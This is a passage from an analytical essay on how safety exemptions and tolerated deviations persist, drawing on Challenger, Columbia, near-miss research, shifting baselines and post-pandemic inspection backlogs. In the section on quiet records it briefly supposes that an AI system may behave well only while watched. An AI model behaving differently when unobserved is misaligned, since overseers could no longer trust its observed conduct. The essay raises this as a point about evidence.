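According to the Presidential Commission, the officials who made the final launch decisions knew nothing of the constraint or the waivers. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol proposed closing this one, although its engineers were still working on a fix. Brian Russell, who drafted the proposal, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it". Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but on 23 January 1986 staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed. Challenger flew five days later. Mulloy testified that he had waived the constraint for that flight too, but the Commission found no record of that waiver.

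### Bad management, scarce resources or normal procedure

The Rogers Commission blamed managers for much of this. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission thought managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous. The Commission said they accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". The night before the launch, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, who had advised against flying below 53°F.

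The Commission also blamed the schedule. NASA planned to fly 24 times a year by 1990, but the nine flights of 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. Skilled people were leaving as the flight rate rose, and some contract workers at the launch site worked at least 72 hours a week.

Vaughan had expected to write a book about misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". When she read the original documents, she decided that the Commission had misunderstood how people at NASA talked. Waiving a requirement sounded reckless to outsiders, but NASA granted waivers through a formal process. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she studied the three decisions that looked most like rule-breaking and concluded that all had followed NASA's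 rules. Feynman had compared the launches to Russian roulette, but Vaughan rejected the comparison because engineers had analysed the damage and believed that flying was safe.

Vaughan's account fits 1984 better than the months before the accident, when several engineers no longer thought the damage was normal. On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's head of engineering in writing that a similar failure in another joint could kill the crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors, but admitted he had not told "the right people". Managers also broke at least one NASA rule by not reporting launch constraints to the next level up. Even so, Boisjoly's testimony supports Vaughan. He told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal circumstances, meaning conditions within the existing data.

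The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated a later shuttle disaster, put more weight on scarce resources. It listed years of tight budgets among the causes and described NASA as trying to do too much with too little. Vaughan agrees that money and deadlines shaped what engineers thought was reasonable. But she points out that, under the same budget and schedule, NASA always stopped flying to fix problems it saw as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. Scarcity explains why nobody paid for a thorough study of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate, but not why the problem seemed tolerable in the first place.

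Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to restore an old rule. A larger budget will help if money is the obstacle, but staff who have stopped noticing that they are departing from the rule will not ask for the money.

### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. The damage caused Columbia to break up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had been striking shuttles for years, and soon after the accident the programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

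Vaughan's *System Effects* argues that NASA accepted the foam the same way it had accepted the O-ring damage. When a flight with little or no damage followed a damaged one, the latest fix seemed to have worked. Engineers did not expect very unusual incidents to happen again, and damage that appeared often came to look like normal behavior for the shuttle.

To prevent a repeat of the Challenger accident, NASA had grounded the shuttle for almost three years, redesigned the joint and begun to record every anomaly. It also created a new safety office, but the safety staff at its centers still relied on funding from the programmes they oversaw. Later budget cuts reduced their numbers and moved more of their work to contractors, and each safe flight made those cuts easier to justify. Vaughan adds that attention often fades after an accident as old habits return, although she says nobody can know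 how much this mattered at NASA.

The Columbia board agreed with Vaughan that the two accidents had similar causes, but its agreement is not independent confirmation. She worked on the investigation and largely wrote the report's chapter comparing the accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

Both cases also come from flights that ended in disaster. The shuttle had problems with many parts on every mission, and NASA must have accepted many problems that never hurt anyone. Some of those decisions were probably sound, because engineers have to revise their expectations when a new machine doesn't behave as they predicted. They can limit the danger by comparing each departure with the original requirement as well as with the last departure they approved. In 1985, NASA would have had to ask why the O-rings were burning at all.

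### Experiments on near misses

Shuttle managers had deadlines and reputations to protect. The business researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have studied whether near misses mislead people with much less at stake. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), they argue that people count such events as successes and so feel safer, even if the calculated chance of failure is the same.

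In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about a near miss. They reported that people who knew about near misses tended to choose the riskier option.

Whether it is a mistake to feel safer after earlier successes depends on how reliable the failure data are. Suppose the estimated risk of crossing in a storm is 1 in 5, and three earlier ferries crossed safely. Even at that risk, three safe crossings in a row have a 51 per cent chance. If the estimate comes from hundreds of crossings, the three ferries should change it by almost nothing. But if the captain thinks the true risk could just as well be 1 in 50, three safe crossings are 1.8 times as likely at the lower risk, so it is reasonable to feel somewhat safer, but a mistake to feel much safer.

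Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that near misses do not always encourage risk-taking. They studied decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm, and they excluded cases in which a last-minute rescue averted disaster. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and took more risk, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. But a near miss can prompt people to act if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

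Similarly, the soot on shuttle flight 51-C alarmed Boisjoly, who had seen it himself, while officials higher up read on a single page that the risk was acceptable. A crack in a ferry could therefore strengthen the case for inspections if the ministry hears about it from the people who found it, but weaken the case if the ministry hears only that the plate held.

These experiments asked individuals to make choices in imaginary situations. An agency renewing an exemption has specialists and written procedures, which may correct the error or, as at NASA, repeat it.

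### What ten quiet years can show

Suppose the ministry does not know whether, without inspections, the yearly chance of a fatal ferry sinking is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. If it is 1 in 1,000, the chance of ten years without one is 0.999¹⁰, or 0.990. If it is 1 in 100, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. Ten years without a fatal sinking are therefore only 1.09 times as probable under the lower risk as under the higher one.

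An official who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now put the chance that the lower one is correct at 52 per cent. It would take about 254 quiet years to raise the odds in its favour tenfold, but a single sinking would cut them to a tenth. Quiet years are therefore weak evidence of safety when accidents would be rare either way, yet they are what officials see when they review the exemption.

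Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the chance of disaster on each flight is p, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)²⁴, which equals 5 per cent when p is 0.117. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this record ruled out only risks above about 12 per cent per flight.

Feynman found that working engineers in the shuttle programme put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The shuttle's own record was short, so earlier rockets gave him a better basis for an estimate. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed. Allowing for the early failures of new designs, he thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature solid-fuel rocket, and that great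 care might bring the figure below 1 in 100.

If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 per cent. If the managers were right, it was almost 100 per cent. The record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only 1.27, although the two estimates were a thousand times apart. To show from flights alone that the risk was below 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or 12,500 years at 24 flights a year. When NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two crews in 135 flights, or about one in every 68. Under the managers' estimate, the chance of losing two or more was about one in a million.

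Feynman thought NASA could have learned much more from near failures than from the absence of accidents. If the chance of a disaster were really 1 in 100,000, flights should have been almost free of trouble. Instead, heat or gas had reached the rings in the joints between booster segments on at least seven of the 24 flights. The joints held each time, but at the same 95 per cent level, seven successes rule out only failure rates above 35 per cent on flights with such damage. Each result also depended on conditions that nobody fully understood.

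### When a quiet record is good evidence

A record without accidents is better evidence of safety when there have been many chances for something to go wrong. Hospitals had treated 31,000 patients at home by October 2024. A danger that killed 1 in 1,000 of them would have caused about 31 deaths, enough for hospitals to notice if they were looking. In contrast, a ferry ministry may wait decades for its first accident, so it can learn faster by counting cracks and leaks or by using records from countries with more ferries.

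The record must also cover the conditions people will face next. Before Challenger's final flight, the coldest launch had been at 53°F, while Challenger's joints were at about 31°F. Twenty-four safe flights in warmer weather could not show that the O-rings would seal in that cold. Similarly, an AI system's good behaviour while people are watching may not show how it behaves when they aren't.

Uneventful cases can also reveal a risk when investigators compare them with the others. On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. When the Commission added the flights without damage, it found that three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above had damage in the joints between segments, compared with all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights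 would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300.

A record of failures can also show that a system is getting safer. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures of the shuttle's main engines in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. Engineers had studied each failure and tried to fix it. Feynman took the decline to mean that they had solved many of the early problems, but he still expected at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine on each mission.

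### From gradual drift to crisis exemptions

NASA abandoned its rule against burned O-rings in small steps, not because of an emergency, and never promised to restore it. A crisis exemption usually begins on a known date, and an official knows the original rule is no longer in force. That should make it easier to compare current practice with the old standard. Applying Vaughan's theory to crisis exemptions is therefore an inference, since the shuttle case did not involve one.

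The inference is strongest for exemptions that officials renew repeatedly or widen in stages. Hospitals with a home-care waiver could begin with patients who need little attention and gradually accept sicker ones, comparing each new group with the last. The inference is weaker for an exemption that stays the same, where the more likely danger is the simpler mistake of treating quiet years as proof of safety, which can happen without any change in the standard.

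NASA redesigned the shuttle's booster joint only after Challenger, and it reconsidered the foam only after Columbia. If crisis exemptions work the same way, those covering rare disasters should last longest, and the original rule should return suddenly after an accident. Exemptions whose harms appear every week should be easier to correct, because officials can see the problem without waiting for a disaster.

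## Forgetting what the old rule was for

The engineers who came to accept damaged O-rings had started from a standard that allowed no damage, but an inspector who joins the ferry ministry three years into the exemption has never worked under the old rule. She has never seen a ferry in dry dock for a routine inspection, and ferries that sail for years without one seem normal to her. A proposal to restore the six-monthly inspection will sound to her like a new rule with a new cost. She will ask what problem it would solve, and the colleagues who could have told her may have left.

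### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem in his own field, in the paper *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as the baseline and measures later losses from there. If a stock falls by 30 per cent during each of three careers, from 100 to 70, then to 49 and then to 34, each scientist sees a loss of 30 per cent, although the total loss is 66 per cent. The third may also propose 49 as the target for recovery, because that is the level she remembers.

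Fishers also mistake present conditions for normal ones. In Mexico's Gulf of California, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs, yet few of the young ones realized that large fish had ever been common. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly said that countering this loss of memory requires information from the past, which many fisheries scientists regard as anecdotal.

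Staff hired during an exemption are in a similar position to Pauly's younger scientists, except that the original safety rule is still on file, whereas there may be no count of the fish from a century ago. The ministry can easily find out that inspections used to happen every six months, but it may struggle to find out why.

The baseline can also shift more than once. If the ministry brings inspections back at twelve-month intervals, later recruits will assume twelve months was the original rule and judge the next relaxation against that.

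Vaughan's normalization of deviance can produce the same result, but in that case the same people gradually change their judgement as they accept one departure after another. Under a shifting baseline, nobody has to change their mind, because the people who believed in the old rule leave and their replacements never believed in it. Looking at who objects to the exemption can help tell the two apart. If long-serving inspectors are worried and recent recruits are not, the baseline has probably shifted. If neither group is worried, the long-serving inspectors have probably got used to the exemption, and they will pass that attitude on to the people they train.

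### How the reason gets lost

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI for fourteen years, wrote in *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) that "organisations have no memory; only people have memories and they move on". He observed that after about ten years most of the staff at a plant have changed. Someone who wants to cut costs then asks why the plant follows a slow procedure, nobody can remember, and the plant may drop it. Kletz did not fault this person for asking, since cutting costs is a sensible aim.

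Training can lapse too. The University of Bristol (2018) found that cuts in training and competence, often because of tight budgets, had frequently made matters worse in the major accidents it studied. An exemption can reduce training even without a budget cut, because new crews don't need to learn how to prepare a hull for an inspection that will not take place.

People who stay can also lose their skills. *The institutional memory hypothesis and the procyclicality of bank lending behaviour* (2003) proposes that banks ease their lending standards as time passes since their last wave of bad loans, partly because a growing share of loan officers have never lived through one and partly because the other officers' skills get rusty.

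Often nobody recorded the reason for a rule in a form that later staff could use. *Organisational Amnesia* (Berman and Wright, 2015) describes a plant with a limit on how much material it may hold. Small overruns cause no harm, so staff stop taking the limit seriously, and eventually someone asks to relax it because experience suggests it is too cautious. Even a thorough procedure for reviewing such requests depends on someone taking part who knows why the limit was there.

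Some old rules should be dropped, and *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that companies often have to forget in order to learn. But once the ministry no longer knows why it required inspections, it cannot tell whether they were useless. That also makes it harder to show that keeping the exemption is justified.

### Accidents that happened again

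Kletz collected accidents that had recurred in the same company ten or more years apart. In 1928, workers at a British chemical site closed a valve to keep hydrogen out of a pipe they were modifying. The valve leaked, a workman struck a match to see what he was doing, and the explosion killed one man. The accident report advised staff never to rely on a valve alone and to insert a slip-plate, a solid plate that blocks the pipe. The following year, the company gave every employee a safety handbook that repeated this advice. But over time, staff stopped using slip-plates for repairs, except when someone had to go inside a vessel.

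By 1967 the company had a second site 10 km away. A fitter there took the cover off a pump while a valve in the pipe feeding it was open. Hot oil escaped and caught fire, killing three men and destroying the unit. The company again required slip-plates for all but the quickest jobs. Staff at the new site remembered the accident, but staff at the original site did not. In 1987 workers at the original site relied on closed valves to keep hydrogen out of a pipe. Two of the valves leaked, and the resulting explosion injured a welder. The accident report recommended slip-plates but did not mention the earlier accidents, which its author probably did not know about.

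Kletz did not know why staff had stopped using slip-plates. He suggested that people who remembered the accident had left, and that engineers had kept designing pipework that made slip-plates hard to fit. The second explanation is closer to sunk investment than to forgetting. Kletz chose these cases because the accidents had recurred, so they cannot show how often companies forget a lesson.

Another of his cases is closer to a crisis exemption. A compressor exploded after a gasket leaked. Seven years earlier, someone had fitted a different type of gasket from the original, probably as a temporary measure. At later overhauls, maintenance workers replaced it with another of the same type. They probably didn't know they were continuing an exception, because the part they took out looked like the standard one.

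### How quickly staff turn over

If 15 per cent of the ministry's staff leave each year and everyone is equally likely to go, the share of the original staff remaining after t years is 0.85 to the power t. Half have left after a little over four years, 44 per cent remain after five, and 20 per cent remain after ten.

These figures show how soon people who never worked under the old rule become the majority. But a single person who remembers the reason for it may be enough to save it, so it also matters how many people knew the reason when the exemption began:

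| Years since the exemption began | Original staff still there | Chance that nobody who knew the reason is left, if 1 person knew | If 3 knew | If 10 knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 0.3% | Almost 0 |
| 5 | 44% | 56% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 20% | 80% | 52% | 11% |

The reason for a rule may be forgotten within a few years if only one specialist knows it, but will probably survive a decade if ten people do. Even then, the one or two people who still remember it may be too junior or too few to persuade the rest.

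Some staff are more likely to leave than others. If half the staff leave at 5 per cent a year and the other half at 25 per cent, 33 per cent of the original staff remain after ten years, compared with 20 per cent if everyone left at 15 per cent. Retirement has the opposite effect, because it removes the people who have been there longest and are most likely to know why the rule exists.

Most pandemic exemptions ended before enough staff had left for this mechanism to matter. The EPA's enforcement policy lasted less than six months, and at this rate about 7 per cent of staff would leave in that time. The truck drivers' waiver lasted more than two and a half years, long enough for about a third to leave, but the normal limits still applied to ordinary freight. As a rough guide, more than 70 per cent of staff remain after an exemption of under two years. A workplace that loses half its staff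 every year, as one with many seasonal jobs might, would fall to about 70 per cent in six months.

Some longer exemptions are also unlikely to cause forgetting. By 2030 the hospital-at-home waiver will have run for more than nine years, but hospital wards will still have nurses on site. Twenty chicken plants have been allowed to run at 175 birds a minute since the late 1990s, so few of their workers can have worked under a lower limit. But FSIS still has the 140 limit in its rules, and the UFCW has sued over the effects of faster lines on workers. Forgetting is more likely when an exemption lasts a long time, covers everyone and has no outside opponents.

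### Evidence from floods and drug companies

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, tested how quickly people forget a danger by measuring how high 1,293 Czech towns and villages stood above the nearest river or stream. Each settlement was founded within 25 years before or 50 years after one of seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845.

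Fanta and colleagues found that people founded settlements on higher ground in the 25 years after a flood than in the 25 years before it. In the next 25 years, new settlements were back at about their pre-flood height, and there was no significant change over the third and fourth generations. A model in which the height rose and then fell fitted the data better than one with a steady trend (p = 0.015). The researchers concluded that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses.

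However, Fanta and colleagues observed only where people settled, not what they remembered. They acknowledge that founders may have known about the floods and decided that living near water was worth the risk. The researchers selected floods in the Vltava river basin and used the rest of the country as a comparison, but settlements moved uphill even more outside the basin. They point out that many of the floods also hit other parts of Central Europe, which is plausible but leaves the study without an area that the floods clearly missed. Because the study groups settlements into 25-year periods, it also cannot show whether people became less cautious after 15 years or 30.

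If the researchers' interpretation is right, memory should fade faster in a workplace. Many villagers stayed for life, whereas at 15 per cent turnover a year, fewer than 2 per cent of staff would remain after 25 years.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) developed the theory in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, then tested it on firms that introduced new drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of the 146 firms, 48 had a serious drug error in that period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Such errors can lead a company to withdraw a drug or add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, to its label.

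After an error, firms tested their drugs more, published more articles about new clinical trials and applied for fewer patents. The researchers took trials and articles as signs of attention to safety, and patents as signs of attention to innovation. These changes faded with time.

One possible reason is that the firms had finished the trials they needed to deal with the faulty drug. But *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures*, a 2016 article by one of the researchers, says that firms also paid more attention to the safety of their other products, which suggests a broader change. The researchers list staff turnover among the causes of forgetting, along with new executives, reorganization, pressure from investors and long periods without a serious error. The published results are good evidence that caution fades after an error, but because they do not separate these causes,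 they are only weak evidence that staff turnover is responsible.

### What preserves the memory

Writing down the reason for a rule is necessary but may not be enough. The 1928 lesson about slip-plates was in a handbook that every employee received. Another company in Kletz's book noted when it started using ethylene, a flammable gas, that excellent ventilation was essential. Thirty years later, ethylene leaked and exploded in an unventilated area under the company's compressors, killing four men. Fanta and colleagues concluded that chronicles of past floods had little effect on where people built.

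Kletz therefore recommended attaching a note to each rule that explains why it exists and describes an accident it would have prevented. He wanted control rooms to keep a folder of reports on past accidents for new staff to read and managers to consult. He also advised against abandoning any procedure before finding out why it was introduced. He thought discussions worked better than lectures, so he would describe an old accident to a group of staff and ask them to work out why it happened and how to prevent another.

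When the ministry suspends inspections, the people who know their purpose are still there, so it can do some of this in advance. The exemption order could name the accident that led to the rule, list the faults that inspectors usually found and explain how to restart inspections. The ministry could also keep inspecting a few ferries, so that some staff still know how.

An outside check may still be necessary. Berman and Wright argue that whatever lowers an organization's standards often weakens its internal oversight too, and they recommend a regulator or other external authority with the power to demand changes. This helps less when the regulator granted the exemption, because its staff also turn over.

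The safety newsletter that Kletz started at ICI in 1968 shows how much such efforts depend on individuals. By the mid-1970s, about 2,500 copies went out each month to readers inside and outside the company. Kletz retired in 1982, and the newsletter ended about 18 months later, when his successor took early retirement (Kletz, 2008, *Accidents of the Next 15 Years?*). The Institution of Chemical Engineers later decided to put all 171 issues online because most of the kinds of accidents they described were still happening.

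## Loss of inspectors and safety records

Even after a safety exemption is cancelled, its effects can persist because too few inspectors remain to enforce the rule. Suppose a ministry waives hull inspections for ferries during a flood and cancels the exemption on the day the bridges reopen. During the flood it moved half its inspectors to directing traffic at the landings, and several then found other jobs. Every ferry is now overdue for inspection, and the remaining inspectors cannot reach them all for months. Ferries continue to sail uninspected, although the rule is back in force, the ministry remembers exactly why it was introduced, and nobody has lobbied against it.

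### How long a backlog lasts

Suppose an agency has to inspect 1,000 sites every year and has enough staff for 1,050 inspections. A one-year suspension leaves a backlog of 1,000 inspections. The agency can make up only 50 of them a year on top of its regular inspections, so clearing the backlog takes 20 years. If it loses a tenth of its capacity during the suspension, it can do only 945 inspections a year, and the backlog grows by 55 a year.

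New food and drug inspectors may take two to three years to train fully, according to GAO, so hiring helps slowly. If, on the day inspections resumed, the agency replaced the tenth of its inspectors it had lost, but the recruits could not inspect until fully trained, it would need 24 to 26 years in all.

This arithmetic treats every missed inspection as a job that still has to be done. That is right for complaints, which each need an investigation, but it usually overstates the backlog of routine checks, because one visit shows the present state of a site however many visits it has missed. If each site's next inspection is due a year after its last, an agency with staff for 1,050 inspections a year can visit all 1,000 sites in about 11 months and be back on schedule. An agency with staff for 945 takes nearly 13 months, so about 55 sites are overdue at any time, but that number doesn't grow.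 A backlog of routine inspections that lasts for years therefore probably means that the agency has lost capacity or that its inspectors are busy with other work.

### Nursing homes

Federal law requires a full, unannounced inspection of every American nursing home at least every 15 months, which state agencies carry out for CMS. In March 2020 CMS suspended these inspections and moved inspectors to shorter visits that checked infection control, though states still investigated the most serious complaints. *Onsite Surveys of Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a report by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS), found that these visits turned up few problems, partly because they were narrow and brief. The low count is therefore weak evidence that care was good.

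In August 2020 CMS let states resume standard surveys of nursing homes "as soon as they have the resources", but the change achieved little at first. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *States' Backlogs of Standard Surveys of Nursing Homes Grew Substantially* (2021) reports that in June 2020, 8 per cent of homes had gone at least 16 months without a standard survey. By 31 May 2021 the figure was 71 per cent (10,913 of 15,295 homes), ranging from 22 per cent in New Mexico to 96 per cent in Connecticut.

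The suspension accounts for only part of this. States had nine and a half months between the day CMS lifted it and the date of the count. The law requires each state to average no more than 12 months between surveys, a pace that would have covered nearly four fifths of homes in that time. States had surveyed 29 per cent in the whole 16 months. But those months included the pandemic's worst winter, and state officials had already reported trouble finding surveyors and protective equipment.

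Many states filled the gap with contractors. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States' Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026) reports that 25 states used contract surveyors, and attributes this to staffing shortages and backlogs that the pandemic made worse. The auditors questioned 14 of these states and found that all could improve their controls. States that set standards for contract surveyors, such as a year's experience, left it to the contractors to check that the standards were met. CMS could not readily tell which surveys contractors had done, so it would struggle to find out whether they miss more problems than state employees do. CMS said it lacked the staff to monitor the states' use of contractors.

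CMS also told states to halve their overdue surveys in fiscal year 2023, and 20 of the 34 states it scored did so, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes. *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, gives the latest figures. By mid-2026, 87 per cent of homes had received a standard survey within the previous 15 months. About 10 per cent had last had one between January 2024 and February 2025, and the other 3 per cent, roughly 440 homes, had gone more than two years without one. The overdue share, 13 per cent, is now not far above the 8 per cent of June 2020, especially as KFF's cut-off is a month stricter. Clearing most of the backlog took more than five years.

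Routine surveys have lost priority. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS budget proposal would shift nursing facility oversight* reports that recertification and validation surveys are projected to fall by about a third, from 27,658 in fiscal year 2019 to 18,901 in 2026, while complaint surveys rise from 69,779 to 82,890. Complaints are often urgent, but a resident with dementia and no visitors may never make one, and KFF found that three quarters of the deficiencies in the latest cycle came from standard surveys.

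The rule is also returning in a weaker form. From 8 September 2026, about 12 per cent of homes, which CMS rates as lower risk, get a shorter survey with a smaller sample of residents, according to the Long Term Care Community Coalition's *LTCCC Alert on CMS Risk Based Survey Policy July 2026* (2026). The coalition, an advocacy group, says this will expose residents to avoidable harm. CMS (2026) says the change directs the states' limited resources to homes where residents are at greater risk, and that a pilot in 22 states was successful. The change could be a sensible use of scarce surveyors if the shorter survey finds nearly everything a full one would. Federal surveyors can test this by reinspecting a home within 60 days and comparing the results, but KFF reports that CMS planned fewer of these validation inspections for fiscal year 2026 because of the previous autumn's government shutdown.

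### Drug factories

The FDA paused most inspections of drug factories in March 2020. It resumed normal domestic inspections in July 2021 and began to resume foreign ones in March 2022. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) gives the totals for each fiscal year, which ends in September:

| Fiscal year | Domestic inspections | Foreign inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 694 | 977 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 376 | 374 | 750 |
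| 2021 | 306 | 59 | 365 |
| 2022 | 487 | 276 | 763 |
| 2023 | 444 | 621 | 1,065 |

The FDA's shortage of investigators grew as inspections restarted, with vacancies rising from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the agency hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 positions and lost 105. It attributed the departures to travel, pay, poor training, heavy workloads and work-life balance. GAO found that the agency had plans to address pay and training but had not fully addressed travel and workload, because possible solutions might leave it unable to do enough inspections.

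Recruits also cannot do all the work of the people they replace, because they start with domestic inspections and need experience before they go abroad. About a third of the pool could not yet inspect a foreign factory independently, according to MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025), which cites GAO. This may help explain why inspections in 2023 were 36 per cent below their 2019 level, although only 16 per cent of the main pool's positions were vacant in mid-2024.

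As the FDA postponed routine visits, there were more factories that it had never inspected or had not inspected for five years. GAO warned in 2021 that inspecting these factories would leave fewer visits for those that the FDA's risk model ranked as most dangerous. For 2024, the FDA planned shorter inspections of some low-risk sites to free up time, and the share of planned visits going to riskier sites rose for the first time since the pandemic began.

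Reports from trusted foreign regulators fill part of the gap, but not in India or China, where the FDA has been short of investigators. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for fiscal year 2025 counts 392 routine inspections by other regulators that the agency accepted, 368 in the European Union and 24 in the United Kingdom. In June 2024, the FDA had filled only three of its seven investigator posts in India and two of nine in China.

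FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gives 1,248 drug quality inspections in fiscal year 2025, up from 972 the year before. *Somewhere in Time* (Claud and Schwartz, 2025) puts the 2019 total on this narrower measure at just over 1,300. Almost all of the increase in 2025 was in domestic inspections, which rose from 432 to 702, while foreign inspections rose from 540 to 546. Some of the increase may come from counting more kinds of site, because the 2025 edition was the first to include makers of medical gases, almost all of them in the United States.

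Foreign food inspections are further behind. In August 2026 FDA inspectors made their first visit since 2019 to a Mexican lettuce farm that the agency had linked to an outbreak of the parasite cyclospora, according to NDTV's *Cyclospora Outbreak Follows Years Of Declining Foreign Food Inspections*, an Associated Press story. Mexican authorities say they found no problem at the farm, and an earlier inspection might not have prevented the outbreak. The agency has also cut more than half the staff who booked travel, so inspectors arrange most of their own trips.

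### Pollution records

Inspectors can make overdue visits later, but smokestack emissions that went unmeasured in April 2020 can't be measured afterward. After the EPA issued its pandemic policy on missed monitoring, many states, which do much of the enforcement of federal environmental law, adopted similar policies. For the Associated Press article *Thousands Allowed To Bypass Environmental Rules In Pandemic*, Knickmeyer, Bussewitz and colleagues (2020) asked all 50 states for their records and found that authorities had granted waivers in more than 3,000 cases, the overwhelming majority of those requested. Some waivers allowed less monitoring at Texas refineries and at an army depot in Kentucky that was dismantling nerve-gas warheads. The count is rough because states kept their records in different ways and New York supplied none.

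The EPA ended federal relief on 31 August 2020, a date it set after Democratic lawmakers, several states and its own inspector general objected that the policy had no clear end (Wilner, 2020, *EPA's relaxed enforcement of pollution reporting due to COVID-19 ends in August*).

Firms did about 2,000 fewer smokestack tests in March and April 2020 than in the same months of 2019, a fall of 40 per cent, according to *More Permission to Pollute* by EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental data. Reports of serious violations of the Clean Air Act also fell, as they would with fewer tests even if no smokestack became cleaner. If one test in 50 finds a violation, the roughly 5,000 tests implied for those months of 2019 would find 100, and the 3,000 in 2020 would find 60. SkyTruth's *EPA's temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting* (2022) describes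 a similar drop in pollution reports, although lockdowns had also closed some of the businesses that cause spills.

Claudia Persico and a co-author at American University avoided this problem by using air sensors instead of firms' reports. In counties with six or more sites that must report emissions, they compared changes in pollution after the EPA's announcement with local COVID-19 cases and deaths, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. Their working paper suggested that the policy had worsened pollution and its effect on COVID-19 deaths, according to Reilly's (2020) *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*. Andrew Wheeler, who ran the EPA, dismissed it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because industrial counties may have differed from others that spring in ways unrelated to the policy, such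 as how many people kept going to work.

Vermont Law School's *Federal Dereliction of Duty* (2021) concludes that nobody can know the full harm, because the policy severely limited data collection and the national network of air monitors has gaps. Anyone who wants to restore or strengthen a rule after an exemption has to show what harm the exemption did, but firms that stopped measuring have no data to provide. FSIS created a similar gap when it stopped requiring worker-safety data from chicken plants running faster lines. A regulator can avoid such gaps by still requiring firms to measure when it waives a limit, or by testing a random sample of exempt sites itself.

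### Older shortages

Many of these agencies were falling behind before the pandemic, so chronic underfunding might explain their backlogs better than any exemption does. *Hoping for a new survey day*, published by McKnight's, reported that more than half of states repeatedly missed nursing-home survey requirements over four years ending in 2018. CMS's survey budget stayed at about $397 million a year from 2019 to 2022 while prices rose by roughly 14 per cent, though Congress added about $100 million for pandemic work. In December 2019, GAO reported that vacancies were reducing FDA drug inspections. EDGI found that few facilities claimed the EPA's exemption even though many failed to report, and attributed this to long-standing problems with compliance and enforcement.

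But old shortages cannot explain the sudden changes, when the share of overdue nursing homes rose from 8 to 71 per cent in a year and drug inspections fell by 78 per cent in two. They better explain the slow recovery. The suspension determines how many inspections an agency has missed, while its earlier funding determines how much spare capacity it has to catch up. An agency with staff for 1,500 inspections a year instead of 1,050 would clear the same backlog of 1,000 in two years.

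Funding also explains less at the FDA than at CMS. After inflation, the FDA's total funding was about the same in 2024 as in 2019, and its staff working on human drugs grew by 18 per cent, according to GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*. Much of the agency's money comes from industry fees that it may spend only on certain activities, such as reviewing new drugs. Its problem was keeping experienced investigators, and by December 2025 it had still not carried out GAO's 2024 recommendations for doing so.

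## The cost of restoring a safeguard before competitors do

A ministry that has lost its inspectors might ask ferry operators to resume hull inspections voluntarily until it can enforce the rule again. Suppose two operators share a crossing and both want inspections back, because a sinking on either line would frighten passengers away from both. If only one resumes them, it has to take ferries out of service and raise its fares, and some of its passengers will switch to the other. Each therefore waits for the other to go first, and neither resumes inspections.

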